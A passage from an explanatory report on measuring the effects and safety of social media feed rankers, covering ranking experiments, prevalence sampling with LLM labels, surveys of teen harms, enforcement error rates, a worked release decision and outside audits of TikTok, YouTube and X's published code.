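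The Facebook study's sample size is a less likely reason. Nyhan and colleagues calculated that their sample was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations, which is smaller than the average effect that Stray and colleagues found.

The platform also matters, because reranking political posts can have little effect on people who hardly see any. About a third of what Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw on X was political, partly because the researchers excluded people with almost no politics in their feeds. On Facebook in 2020, the median share was about 7%.

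The experiments also ran for different lengths of time. The shortest had the largest effect on the feeling thermometer, but this doesn't show that the effect fades, because the studies changed different posts and reported different measures. Piccardi and colleagues report a change in warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues report a change in the gap between the parties. Neither study tested how long the effect lasted after people's feeds returned to normal.

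Both papers equate their results to years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States, about three years and two and a half years respectively. These comparisons give a sense of scale, but they don't mean that a week with a different feed reverses three years of polarization.

### What a small average effect can mean

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is too small to notice in any one person. Suppose polarization follows a bell curve and a new ranker lowers everyone's polarization by that amount. The share of people above the original cutoff for the most polarized 5% would fall to about 4.7%. On a platform with 200 million users, that would be more than 500,000 fewer people above the cutoff.

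The same average could also come from 2.7% of users changing by one standard deviation while the rest didn't change. Most of the experiments are too small to tell which happened.

Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall more if a platform changes everyone's feed, partly because creators might then write more constructive posts. But creators could also learn to imitate the language that a bridging classifier scores highly without becoming less hostile.

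### Well-being and leaving the platforms

The ranking experiments have found little effect on lasting well-being. Gauthier and colleagues detected no change in well-being when they switched X's algorithm on or off, and Stray and colleagues detected no change in mental health. Piccardi and colleagues found changes in anger and sadness, but these were significant only while people were using the feed.

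Some experiments test a much larger change by paying people to leave a platform. In the 2020 project, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% of the participants to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest to deactivate for one week. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues reported in 2025 that the longer break improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users.

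These are average effects of giving up a whole platform, including its ads, messages and contact with friends, so they don't show how much of the harm comes from ranking. They may help explain why ranking experiments find so little. If a ranking change had a fifth of the effect of leaving Facebook, a test would need about 111,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. The null results from experiments with a few thousand people therefore rule out large effects on average well-being but not small ones.

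Leaving a platform can also affect political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization. In the 2020 experiment, deactivation lowered self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the researchers' own significance threshold. Deactivation removes posts from accounts that people already follow, which may be why it can change attitudes when switching to a chronological feed does not.

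All of this evidence on well-being comes from adults, so it can't settle whether ranking harms teenagers.

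## What would an evaluation of a deployed system need to measure?

The experiments on real feeds mostly measured adults' political attitudes, moods and time spent. An evaluation of a system's safety would also need to measure how much harmful content people saw, what they say happened to them, how often moderation made errors, who bore the harm, and whether any of this was changing. Each of these needs its own unit and denominator.

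### Exposure to harmful content

The usual measure of exposure is prevalence, the share of all views that fall on content that breaks a given rule. Its unit is one view, and its denominator is every view on the platform in a day or a quarter:

Prevalence = Σ (views × violation) / Σ views

The sums run over all posts, and "violation" is 1 if a post breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Each post therefore counts in proportion to its views.

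User reports can't replace this count, partly because people who go looking for banned content rarely report it. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed user reports at Pinterest. They also describe how Pinterest has estimated prevalence daily for over a year.

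Nobody can label billions of views a day, so Pinterest labels a sample. Its software gives each post a weight equal to the post's views multiplied by a risk score from the company's existing safety models. The chance of drawing a post is its weight divided by the total of all weights, so popular or suspicious posts are more likely to enter the sample. The software adds a small constant to each score so that even posts the models rate as harmless have some chance of being drawn.

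A sample drawn in this way contains far too many violations. The estimator corrects for this by dividing each sampled post's contribution by its chance of selection, p:

Estimated prevalence = Σ (views × violation / p) / Σ (views / p)

These sums include only the sampled posts. Because p is proportional to views times score, the views cancel, and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1 / score (ignoring the small constant).

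Suppose high-risk posts, with a score of 0.99, get 1% of all views, and low-risk posts, with a score of 0.01, get the other 99%. The two groups have the same total weight, so a sample of 1,000 posts contains about 500 of each. If 200 of the high-risk posts and one of the low-risk posts break the rule, violations make up 20.1% of the sample. The estimator gives a much lower figure:

(200 × 1.01 + 1 × 100) / (500 × 1.01 + 500 × 100) = 0.60%

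The one low-risk violation accounts for a third of this estimate, which would be 0.40% without it and 0.80% with a second one. Poor risk scores therefore make the estimate noisier, though they don't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less accurate in a simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the range of likely error grew by 63%.

An LLM then labels the sampled posts. It receives the images or video frames, the text and a policy description reviewed by Pinterest's experts, and it returns a label with a short reason. Before Pinterest uses a new measure, staff compare the LLM's labels with those of policy experts and with majority votes by three human reviewers. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, never to remove posts, so adjusting its enforcement thresholds doesn't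 change how it measures prevalence.

The last step is a 95% confidence interval. For rare violations, a rough formula is:

Margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(prevalence / effective sample size)

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision. With a prevalence of 0.1% and an effective sample size of 10,000, the margin of error is about 0.06 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0.04% to 0.16%.

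At the same labelling cost, Pinterest's samples contain 6 to 11 times as many violations when it uses the risk scores as when it samples by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can reliably detect a change of 5.0–6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next. LLM labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can examine the method but can't find out how much harmful content its users see.

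### Correcting for wrong labels

Even a small rate of false alarms can badly distort an estimate of something rare. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that a labeller flags (the same thing as recall), and specificity is the share of harmless items that it correctly passes. The observed prevalence mixes real violations with false alarms:

Observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

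Solving for the true prevalence gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

True = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a labeller with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5% gives an observed prevalence of 1.0%. The true prevalence is (0.010 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.900 + 0.995 − 1), or about 0.56%. Of 100,000 views, about 559 are of real violations, and the labeller flags 503 of them. It also flags 497 of the 99,441 harmless views. Nearly half of the views it flags are therefore harmless, even though it labels 99.5% of harmless views correctly.

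The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. The true prevalence is 0.45% if the specificity is 99.4%, but 0.67% if the specificity is 99.6%. People would have to check about 19,000 harmless items to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but it applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. The rate in the example above is far over that threshold.

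The formula can't simply use error rates from an expert-labelled test set. In one policy area, a single human reviewer had a false-alarm rate 2.7 percentage points higher than a majority vote of three LLMs, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless test items. At that rate, the formula would turn an observed prevalence of 1.0% into a negative number. The test items were probably much harder to judge than ordinary posts. Dobi and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating error rates from the random checks on each day's sample.

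### Users' own reports of harm

Prevalence covers only content that breaks a written rule, and it doesn't measure how that content affected anyone. Surveys count people instead of views. Among respondents who used the service in a set period, they measure the share who report a certain experience during that time.

The share of views that contain harmful content can be very different from the share of users who say they have seen it. Social Media Today reported that a complaint on behalf of 33 US states compared Meta's published figure for hate speech, 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, with an internal survey. In that survey, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. Tennessee alleges in its own complaint that Meta publicizes low prevalence figures to make Instagram look safe.

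Both of Meta's numbers could be accurate. Someone who views 250 posts a day sees 1,750 in a week. If one view in 1,000 is of hate speech, and these views are spread at random, about 83% of such users will see some within a week. The survey's figures are lower, perhaps because the same people see hate speech repeatedly, or because users forget some of it or define it differently from Meta. A reader given only the 0.1% prevalence figure could easily conclude that hardly anyone sees hate speech.

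Instagram's most detailed known survey of this kind is the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Researchers surveyed a random sample of users in June and July 2021, according to slides that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). Each person answered questions about five issues drawn at random from a list of 22, including bullying, self-harm, unwanted sexual advances and wrongly removed posts. For each issue, they could say that it had happened in the last seven days, longer ago or never. If it had happened, the researchers asked follow-up questions, such as where in the app it happened and whether it had put the person off posting.

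The researchers also surveyed a holdout group of people who had not received that half-year's changes, to estimate the changes' effects. People with the current version were less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, but more likely to report concerns about their data.

In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues. The list included app crashes and seeing too many ads, so this figure isn't a rate of harm. Some of the more serious problems happened outside the feed. Of the people who reported unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said these came in direct messages, which an evaluation of the feed alone would miss.

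Independent surveys can compare platforms without the companies' consent. The University of Southern California's Neely Center surveyed a panel of US adults six times between March 2023 and January 2025. Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years Since Launching the Social Media Index* reports that in the last round, 33% of X users and 25% of Facebook users had seen content in the past four weeks that they considered "bad for the world". Those were the highest rates among 16 services. But people disagree about what is bad for the world, so an evaluator can't use this question to decide which posts to look for.

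### What internal research on minors measured

The Instagram survey included users as young as 13. *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, by the Japanese newsroom Tansa, reports that it collected 270,000 responses. Tansa interviewed the whistleblower Arturo Béjar, a former Meta employee. Among respondents aged 13 to 15, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance in the past week. Nearly one in five in that age group had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, a figure that became public through a California court case in February 2026.

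Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that the company doesn't generally share their results, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). Meta has also denied the states' wider allegations about harm to children. It admitted no wrongdoing when it settled with them in August 2026, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026).

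Mosseri's objection has some merit. People misremember when things happened, an image can be unwanted without breaking a rule, and people who have had a bad week may be more willing to answer. These problems make it uncertain how common bad experiences are. They matter less when comparing randomly chosen groups, such as users in Instagram's holdout and users of its current version, because they should affect both groups about equally.

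A later independent survey also shows how uncertain the level of exposure is. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 in 2025. In the past four weeks, 13.5% had encountered unwanted sexual images online, compared with 2.0% offline. The online figure is lower than Instagram's 19%, even though it covers four weeks instead of one and many platforms instead of one. The Instagram respondents were younger, came from many countries and answered four years earlier, and the questions may have differed. With only 482 respondents, the result could also be off by about three points in either direction by chance.

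The adolescents' answers about sleep differed much more between services. Among TikTok users, 42.8% said the platform had disrupted their sleep, compared with 28.3% for Instagram, 11.3% for text messaging and 0.6% for email. A prevalence estimate would not measure this harm, because a video that keeps a teenager awake may break no rule.

These surveys cannot show that a platform caused the harm. That requires an experiment. Meta and the survey firm Nielsen ran one in 2020, called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents described in The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). The participants knew they had stopped, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. The larger deactivation experiment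 before the 2020 election also found an improvement, but it was small on average.

### Errors in enforcement

An evaluation of content moderation needs to measure both over-enforcement and under-enforcement. Over-enforcement is the share of all moderation actions that were wrongful, and under-enforcement is the share of all violations, including those the platform caught, that it missed. Both measures are needed because a platform that removed only the most blatant violations would do very well on the first and very badly on the second.

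Appeals are a poor guide to over-enforcement. To appeal, people have to know that the platform acted, understand how to object and think it worth the trouble. Users may never find out that the platform has demoted their posts, and some who do will give up partway through the appeal. The platform also judges the appeals itself, and may use the same model that made the mistake.

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 5% of the removals, and the platform reverses 30% of those. It then knows of 15,000 mistakes, or 1.5% of removals. To estimate the total, it could draw 2,000 of the million removals at random and have experts judge them without knowing the original decision. If the experts find that 160 of the posts broke no rule, the error rate is 8%, with a confidence interval of 6.8–9.2%. That would mean about 80,000 wrongful removals, over five times as many as the platform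 found through appeals. Meta's published precision figures come from similar sampling.

The experts will also make mistakes, so the same correction for wrong labels applies. If they object to 90% of wrongful removals, 3% of correct ones, and 8% of all the removals they review, the true error rate is (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 5.7%.

Measuring under-enforcement requires a sample of the posts that stayed up. If 0.05% of them break a rule, a random sample of 2,000 will contain one violation on average, which is too few to be useful. Pinterest's weighted sampling suits this task if it counts posts instead of views. Suppose the resulting estimate is that 0.05% of a billion remaining posts are violations. The platform then missed 500,000 violations and, if the 8% error rate is accurate, correctly removed 920,000, so it caught about 65% of all violations.

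Re-review can't count posts that people never write because they expect the platform to remove them. Of the 22 issues in the Instagram survey, the belief that the platform had wrongly removed a post ranked fifth for discouraging people from posting. Re-review also applies the platform's own rules, so it won't detect a rule that is too strict or too lenient.

### How harm is distributed across people

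If 1,000 people each view 200 posts in a day, and 200 of those 200,000 views are of self-harm content, the prevalence of that content is 0.1%. Perhaps 200 people saw one such post each, or ten people saw 15 each and another 50 saw one each. The prevalence is the same in both cases, but the risk to those ten people differs.

Dobi and colleagues suggest measuring user reach, the share of daily users who see at least one violating post, but they leave the details to future work. Reach can also mislead, because it ignores how many violating posts each person sees. Suppose a group of 1,000 people has 200 harmful views in total. Reach is 20% if 200 people see one post each, but only 6% if ten people see 15 each and 50 others see one each, so the more worrying pattern looks safer. An evaluation should therefore add up each person's harmful views over a week or more, and report both the average per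 person in the group and the totals for the most exposed 1%. In the second case, that 1% receives three quarters of all the harmful views.

Averages can also hide differences by age and sex. In the Instagram survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys. Boys of that age were more likely to be targets of bullying (14.4% versus 8.6%).

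Such breakdowns are weak mainly because platforms often don't know who belongs to which group. Instagram's survey asked about age last, and only 67.5% of respondents got that far. Instagram's records gave no gender for 27.2% of them. If upset users were more likely to abandon the survey, the age data underrepresents them. Children who give a false age when they sign up are also missing from a platform's figures on minors.

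Small language groups may have too few labels for a precise daily estimate of prevalence. If a platform labels 50,000 views a day and a language accounts for 1% of views, that language will get about 500 labels. With a true prevalence of 0.5%, the margin of error is about 0.6 points, which is larger than the prevalence. Combining 30 days of labels would reduce it to 0.11 points. The platform could also sample more posts in that language and correct for this afterwards, as it does for risk scores.

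More labels won't help if the labeller is less accurate in one language than in another. Suppose two languages both have a true prevalence of 0.56% and a sensitivity of 90%, but the specificity is 99.5% in the first and 98.5% in the second. The observed prevalence will be 1.0% in the first and 2.0% in the second. The platform could mistake this measurement error for worse behaviour by the second language's speakers, so it needs to check error rates separately for each language.

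### Change over time

Change over time is the difference in any of these measures between two dates, usually expressed as a percentage of the earlier level. A platform has to repeat the same measurement to track it, because a change in the rules, the labeller or the users can look like a change in safety.

If the labeller's specificity improves from 99.5% to 99.7% while the true prevalence stays at 0.56%, the observed prevalence will fall from 1.0% to 0.8%. The platform could report a 20% improvement even though nobody's feed had changed. Switching LLMs could easily cause a shift like this. In one of Pinterest's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's.

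Pinterest tries to keep using the same version of a model, and it sometimes relabels old samples after a policy changes so the figures stay comparable. If prevalence jumps unexpectedly, the system labels the same posts again and sends the ones that most influence the estimate to experts. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, day-to-day changes in measured prevalence come less from sampling error than from inconsistent labels and shifts in the topics people post about, neither of which a larger sample fixes.

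Who uses the platform also changes. The share of X users who reported seeing content that was bad for the world did not change significantly in the two years that Motyl covers, but over a quarter of X's monthly US adult users left. If mostly unhappy users left, a steady share would mean that things had become worse for those who stayed. A panel can help check this by following the same people after they leave.

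The platform also needs a long-term holdout group, measured in the same way as other users, to separate the effect of its own choices from that of a war or an election.

### Deciding whether to release a new feed ranker

Suppose a video platform has built a ranker that makes people watch 5% more videos. It gives the ranker to two million randomly chosen users for eight weeks and compares them with two million who keep the old one. The platform sets a limit for each of the five measures before the test starts. All the numbers here are invented.

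The prevalence of self-harm content, corrected for label error, falls from 0.050% to 0.049% of views. But people watch more, so the number of harmful views per person rises by about 3%, with a confidence interval from −1% to 7%. The limit is a 5% rise. Under the usual rule for A/B tests, this result would be "not significant" and the launch would go ahead. For safety, it makes more sense to require the whole interval to lie below the limit. This interval extends above it, so the platform needs more data before it can release the ranker.

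The platform also surveys 90,000 people in each group. The share who report a harmful experience in the past week is 10.0% with the old ranker and 10.1% with the new one. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, which is within the limit of 0.5.

The ranker may change which posts attract reports or reach reviewers, even though it doesn't change the moderation models. Experts therefore re-review 2,000 random enforcement actions from each group and find error rates of 8.0% and 8.2%. The difference of 0.2 points has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the increase is at most about 1.9 points, just inside the limit of 2. The platform should also check that the violations it misses aren't getting more views than before.

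The breakdown by age gives the clearest reason to stop. Among users under 18, the share who see more than 50 dieting videos a week rises from 2.0% to 2.6%, a relative increase of 30%. With 100,000 minors in each group, the interval for this increase is roughly 23–37%, far above the limit of 10%. The gap is also twice as large in the eighth week as in the second, which suggests it is still growing.

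The platform should not release this version of the ranker, however much viewing time it adds. Combining the five measures into one score would let a small benefit to millions of adults outweigh a serious harm to a few thousand teenagers. Exceeding the limit on severe harm should therefore be enough to block a release, while milder results, such as a small rise in complaints about boring videos, can be weighed against the benefits. If a fixed version passes, the platform should still release it in stages and keep a holdout group, because creators won't have adapted to the ranker during the test.

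Statistics can show whether a ranker exceeds a limit, but people have to choose the limit. A team judged by growth in viewing time shouldn't make that choice. A separate safety team could set the limits before each test, and the company could publish them and require a senior executive to sign any exception. Outsiders have a stronger claim to set limits for minors, since the platform earns money from the extra viewing while the children and their families bear the harm.

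External limits on time spent already exist. Meta's August settlement requires a two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and keeps them off Instagram between midnight and 6 a.m., according to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days. Neither term governs what the ranking system shows them in those two hours. A report commissioned by the UK regulator Ofcom, summarized in the OECD's *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to illegal and harmful content*, recommends regular rather than one-off evaluations, so any limits should continue to apply after release.

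| Measure | Unit and denominator | Method | Main weakness | Limit for the new ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Harmful views, out of all views | Weighted sample, with labels corrected for error | Covers only written rules; false alarms distort rare events | Harmful views per person up by no more than 5% |
| Users' reports | People reporting harm, out of users who answered | Repeated random survey | Memory, wording and who chooses to answer | Up by no more than 0.5 points |
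| Enforcement errors | Wrongful actions, out of all actions; missed violations, out of all violations | Blind re-review of random samples | Experts err too, and apply the platform's own rules | Wrongful actions up by no more than 2 points |
| Distribution | Highly exposed people, out of each group | Totals per person, by age and language | Small samples and unknown group membership | Highly exposed minors up by no more than 10% |
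| Change over time | Change in any measure, relative to its earlier level | Repeated measurement and a holdout | Labellers, rules and users change | No harmful gap still growing when the test ends |

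## What can outside researchers test without the platform's help?

Platforms hold most of the data needed to test these systems. Outside researchers can't sample from all the views on a platform or set up a holdout group, but they can open accounts, collect records from willing users, buy ads, read published code and run experiments on platforms that allow them. Some of these methods show what users were exposed to, and some show what caused one feed to differ from another. Very few show which part of the system produced the difference.

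### Test accounts

A sock puppet is an account that software runs as if it were an ordinary user. Researchers control everything the account does, so they can make two accounts behave differently and see how the accounts' feeds diverge.

For *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and the other half for phrases such as "depression help". Each account then scrolled through 40 videos a day while an LLM classified whether each video was about mental health.

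| Viewing rule | Mental health videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Watch mental health videos 25 seconds longer, skip the rest | About 45% |
| Watch every video for 6–8 seconds | About 16–20% |
| Skip mental health videos, watch the rest 25 seconds longer | About 11–13% |

The search phrases had little effect on these shares. Accounts that searched for help and kept watching received more supportive videos, but still received potentially harmful ones, including some about suicide and self-harm. Since the accounts had no history, the experiment is good evidence that viewing time caused the large differences between feeds.

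The percentages are a weaker guide to what people see. The software needed about seven seconds to classify a video, so even the accounts that were avoiding mental health content watched about seven seconds of each video on the subject. A person who swiped away after one second might receive less of it. The accounts that showed the most interest never began to show less, so 45% may be more than most interested people would see.

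### How scripts differ from people

Many bots follow even simpler scripts. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of French political news on YouTube, used bots that started with a random video and let autoplay choose the next four. This is a reasonable way to study autoplay, but people also search, skip and choose videos themselves.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) measured how much those choices matter. The researchers took the viewing histories of 125 people, most of whom watched some far-right content, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos the person had watched. The others followed fixed rules, such as always playing YouTube's top suggestion.

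The rule-following bots watched videos that were less partisan than those the real people had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of partisan content. An auditor who used only these bots would therefore have underestimated how partisan these people's viewing was, while one who looked only at the people might have blamed the recommender for choices the people made themselves. The histories date from 2021 and 2022, so the result may not hold for YouTube now.

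LLMs can make test accounts behave less mechanically. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. GPT-4o played 14 invented people, based on census and polling data, and decided whether to like each post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account browsed both the "For You" feed and the chronological feed.

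Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feeds and were 39% more common in "For You" (95% confidence interval 14–70%), or about 5.4% of posts. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in "For You", while the share of left-leaning posts did not change significantly. Toxic posts were 80% more common in "For You" for accounts with left-leaning personas, but not significantly more common for accounts with right-leaning personas.

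The researchers also changed the age, gender or location that X could detect while keeping an account's behaviour the same. Averaged over all personas, none of the 18 effects remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. X may therefore respond to the same detail differently for different users, but 20 accounts per group are too few to show reliably which users get a different response.

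GPT-4o is an imperfect stand-in for a person. The instructions encouraged it to react to at least one post in five, but many people scroll for much longer without reacting. Every account was also new, so X had little history to draw on.

### When the same test gives a different answer

*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier audits and got different results. The earlier studies found that following a creator affected the feed most, but in early 2025 watching a video for longer had the strongest effect.

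TikTok may have changed its recommender, or some of the bots' likes may never have reached it, which would make liking look unimportant. When Mosnar and colleagues asked TikTok for the data it held on their bots, most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website, while actions in the mobile app appeared as expected. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tests the mobile app instead of the website.

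Feeds also vary a lot by chance. Pairs of bots that behaved identically received feeds that were on average only 10% similar, measured by the videos' hashtags, compared with 35% in one of the earlier studies. An auditor who ran one account of each kind could easily mistake this randomness for an effect of a difference between the accounts. TikTok also banned five bots during the study and 15 more afterwards.

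Researchers can introduce errors when they decide which accounts to keep. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts to look left-leaning or right-leaning, and dropped those whose recommendations did not match the intended leaning. This confirms that TikTok had personalized the remaining accounts as intended, but the results therefore describe only accounts for which personalization worked.

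### What 151 audits found

Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, combined 151 audits from 33 studies of YouTube, search engines, Twitter, Facebook, TikTok and other services. On average, 10.1% of recommendations were bad, or 8.9% without three extreme cases. The median audit found 5.9%.

"Bad" meant potentially harmful and covered things as different as vaccine misinformation, discriminatory job results and adult videos suggested after a children's channel. None of the figures show that a recommendation harmed anyone.

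The 8–10% is also not the share of bad content in an ordinary feed, because auditors tend to look where they expect trouble, and 50 of the 151 audits started from content that was already bad. In one of the extreme cases, researchers searched the Russian search engine Yandex for subjects such as "flat earth", and 72% of the results promoted conspiracy theories. The average also counts each audit once, regardless of how many people see similar recommendations, so it can't be compared directly with prevalence figures such as Meta's 0.1% for hate speech.

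Nearly all the studies date from 2018 to 2023, before LLMs became common in recommenders. The audits that also looked for beneficial recommendations, such as accurate health information, found that these made up about a quarter of all recommendations.

### Data from real users

Under EU privacy law, people can ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it on to researchers, which is called data donation. According to Mosnar and colleagues, Vombatkere and colleagues combined donated TikTok histories with test accounts and found that TikTok had personalized only about 30–50% of videos to the user's interests. Zannettou and colleagues used donated histories to show that people did not watch most videos to the end. Mosnar and colleagues' own bots normally watched each video in full, up to two minutes, so test accounts can also differ from people in how much of each video they watch.

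Donated data show what real people saw over months or years, which new test accounts can't do. But the data don't show what the same person would have seen with a different ranking or different habits, and people willing to share their history may differ from other users. The platform also decides what the donated file includes. If TikTok leaves out likes made on its website, as it did for Mosnar and colleagues, some people will look less active than they were.

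Some records contain only what people chose. Hosseinmardi and colleagues drew their histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans after a company had recorded the panel's desktop browsing. The records show which videos people opened, but not which videos they ignored when YouTube offered them. A browser extension can record the whole feed, although usually only on a computer.

### Ad libraries and test ads

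An ad library is a public archive of the ads a platform has run, often with the advertiser's name and a rough breakdown of who saw each one. Researchers can use it to find a scam campaign or an ad that reached mostly men, but not to tell whether the advertiser's targeting or the platform's delivery caused the imbalance. They also depend on the platform to keep the library complete and searchable. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, one involving its ad library, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026).

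Test accounts offer a partial check because they record ads as they appear. Ads made up about a quarter of the videos that Mosnar and colleagues' bots encountered. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) recorded the ads that TikTok showed to accounts posing as richer and poorer users in March and April 2026. The researchers ran two identical accounts for each setting so they could tell a difference in treatment from chance.

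Buying ads gives better evidence of cause. Imana and colleagues, for example, ran 36 pairs of ads to test Meta's system for housing ads. But the ads reach real people, so researchers have to avoid misleading them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes an audit that advertised only real job openings, so nobody wasted time applying for a fake one.

### Reading X's code

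Researchers have rarely read a platform's code. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study had examined source code, and that one concerned news apps. In November 2026 they published an audit of the code behind X's feed.

The researchers examined the code that X released in September 2025, not the separate, rewritten version that X first published in January 2026. They had started work before the new version appeared, and X's help pages still referred to the older code. Some of the gaps they found may therefore not exist in the newer version, which has included ranking weights since August 2026.

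The older release has about 615,000 lines, far too many to read in order. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and worked backwards:

1. They used X's public statements to list the features that were live or new, such as those that rely on Grok, X's LLM.
2. They found the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each feature.
3. They set aside any code that the current feed never reaches.
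4. They traced each remaining signal back to its source, or to the point where the published code ran out.
5. They graded each component by how much a reader could inspect.

The third step prevented some serious mistakes. In 2023, X's code multiplied the scores of paying, verified authors by 4 for readers who followed them and by 2 for other readers. Those boosts are now either gone or present only in code that no longer runs. The unused code also refers to 36 settings that the release doesn't define, and the researchers could have mistaken these for undisclosed settings in the live system.

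| Grade | What a reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The logic and its settings | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale from 0 to 100 |
| II | The logic, but not the settings in use | The cut in score for posts by accounts the user doesn't follow |
| III | A request to an outside model or service, and what comes back | Grok's labels for each post |
| IV | Only a name | A list of "evergreen" posts, which can reach the feed by extra routes |

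Most posts pass through components of several grades. Suppose a paying user writes a reply, and the software considers showing it to someone who doesn't follow that user. The rule that the reply must be under 48 hours old is fully visible (grade I). An outside model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement (grade III), and the software combines the predictions using unpublished weights (grade II). Two further cuts each multiply the score by 0.75, leaving about 56% of it, unless X has changed the default settings.

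Bekavac and Mayer found 13 "dead-ends", points where code that the feed uses depends on something X did not release:

| Area | Missing from the release | What outsiders can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models (2) | Two models that predict engagement | How posts get their predictions, and whether paying for verification helps |
| Interests and reputation (2) | The services, data and settings behind these scores | How much each score affects ranking |
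| Grok (3) | Its prompts and model, label definitions and topic codes | What makes a post count as "spam" or "low quality" |
| "Evergreen" content (2) | The sources of the lists of posts and videos | Who or what selects them |
| Verification (1) | The source of all badges except the paid blue one | How accounts get them |
| Video carousel (1) | The entire product | How it chooses videos |
| Settings (2) | The 30 ranking weights in use, and the switches for several features | Which actions X rewards, and which features are on |

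All 30 ranking weights in X's code default to zero. That would give every post a score of zero, so X must load the real weights from somewhere else. The code doesn't narrow them down much, since it allows 22 of them to be anything from −10,000 to 10,000.

The audit can't establish what X's live system does. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the published code, and the released settings leave Grok's labels switched off even though X has announced their use. The findings are most useful as a list of precise questions to put to X.

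### Why LLMs make code less informative

The release still contains an abuse classifier from 2023. X withheld its weights and data but published its design, its training code and the eight labels it assigns. For Grok, the code shows only the results, which are 13 pieces of information attached to each post, including whether it is spam, violent or low quality. A filter can then use these to remove the post. A reader can follow the filter's logic exactly but can't tell from the code what Grok treats as spam or how often Grok is wrong.

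A label such as "safety" doesn't reliably show what a list contains. Bekavac and Mayer point to leaked files from Muse, Meta's AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Grok also labels posts as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. But the software can log how many posts of each kind it showed to each user, and the code doesn't show what X does with those logs.

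Publishing Grok's prompts and weights would help, but an auditor who ran the model again on the same post might get a different label. X labels each post once and stores the result, so an auditor would also need the stored labels. Bekavac and Mayer ask for a sample of them, along with:

- Grok's prompts, the definition of each label and its error rates
- the settings in use, including the ranking weights and any variants in A/B tests
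- a list of the code that the live feed actually uses
- a new release whenever the live system changes.

### Should platforms publish more?

Platforms withhold ranking details mainly because the details are trade secrets and could help people manipulate the system. Bekavac and Mayer accept that both reasons put some limits on disclosure, but note that outsiders can't check whether either one justifies a particular omission.

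The trade-secret argument is stronger for trained models than for ranking weights. A competitor that copied X's ranking weights would still lack the model that makes the predictions and the user data behind it. X also published its ranking weights in August 2026, which suggests that it did not consider them essential to its business.

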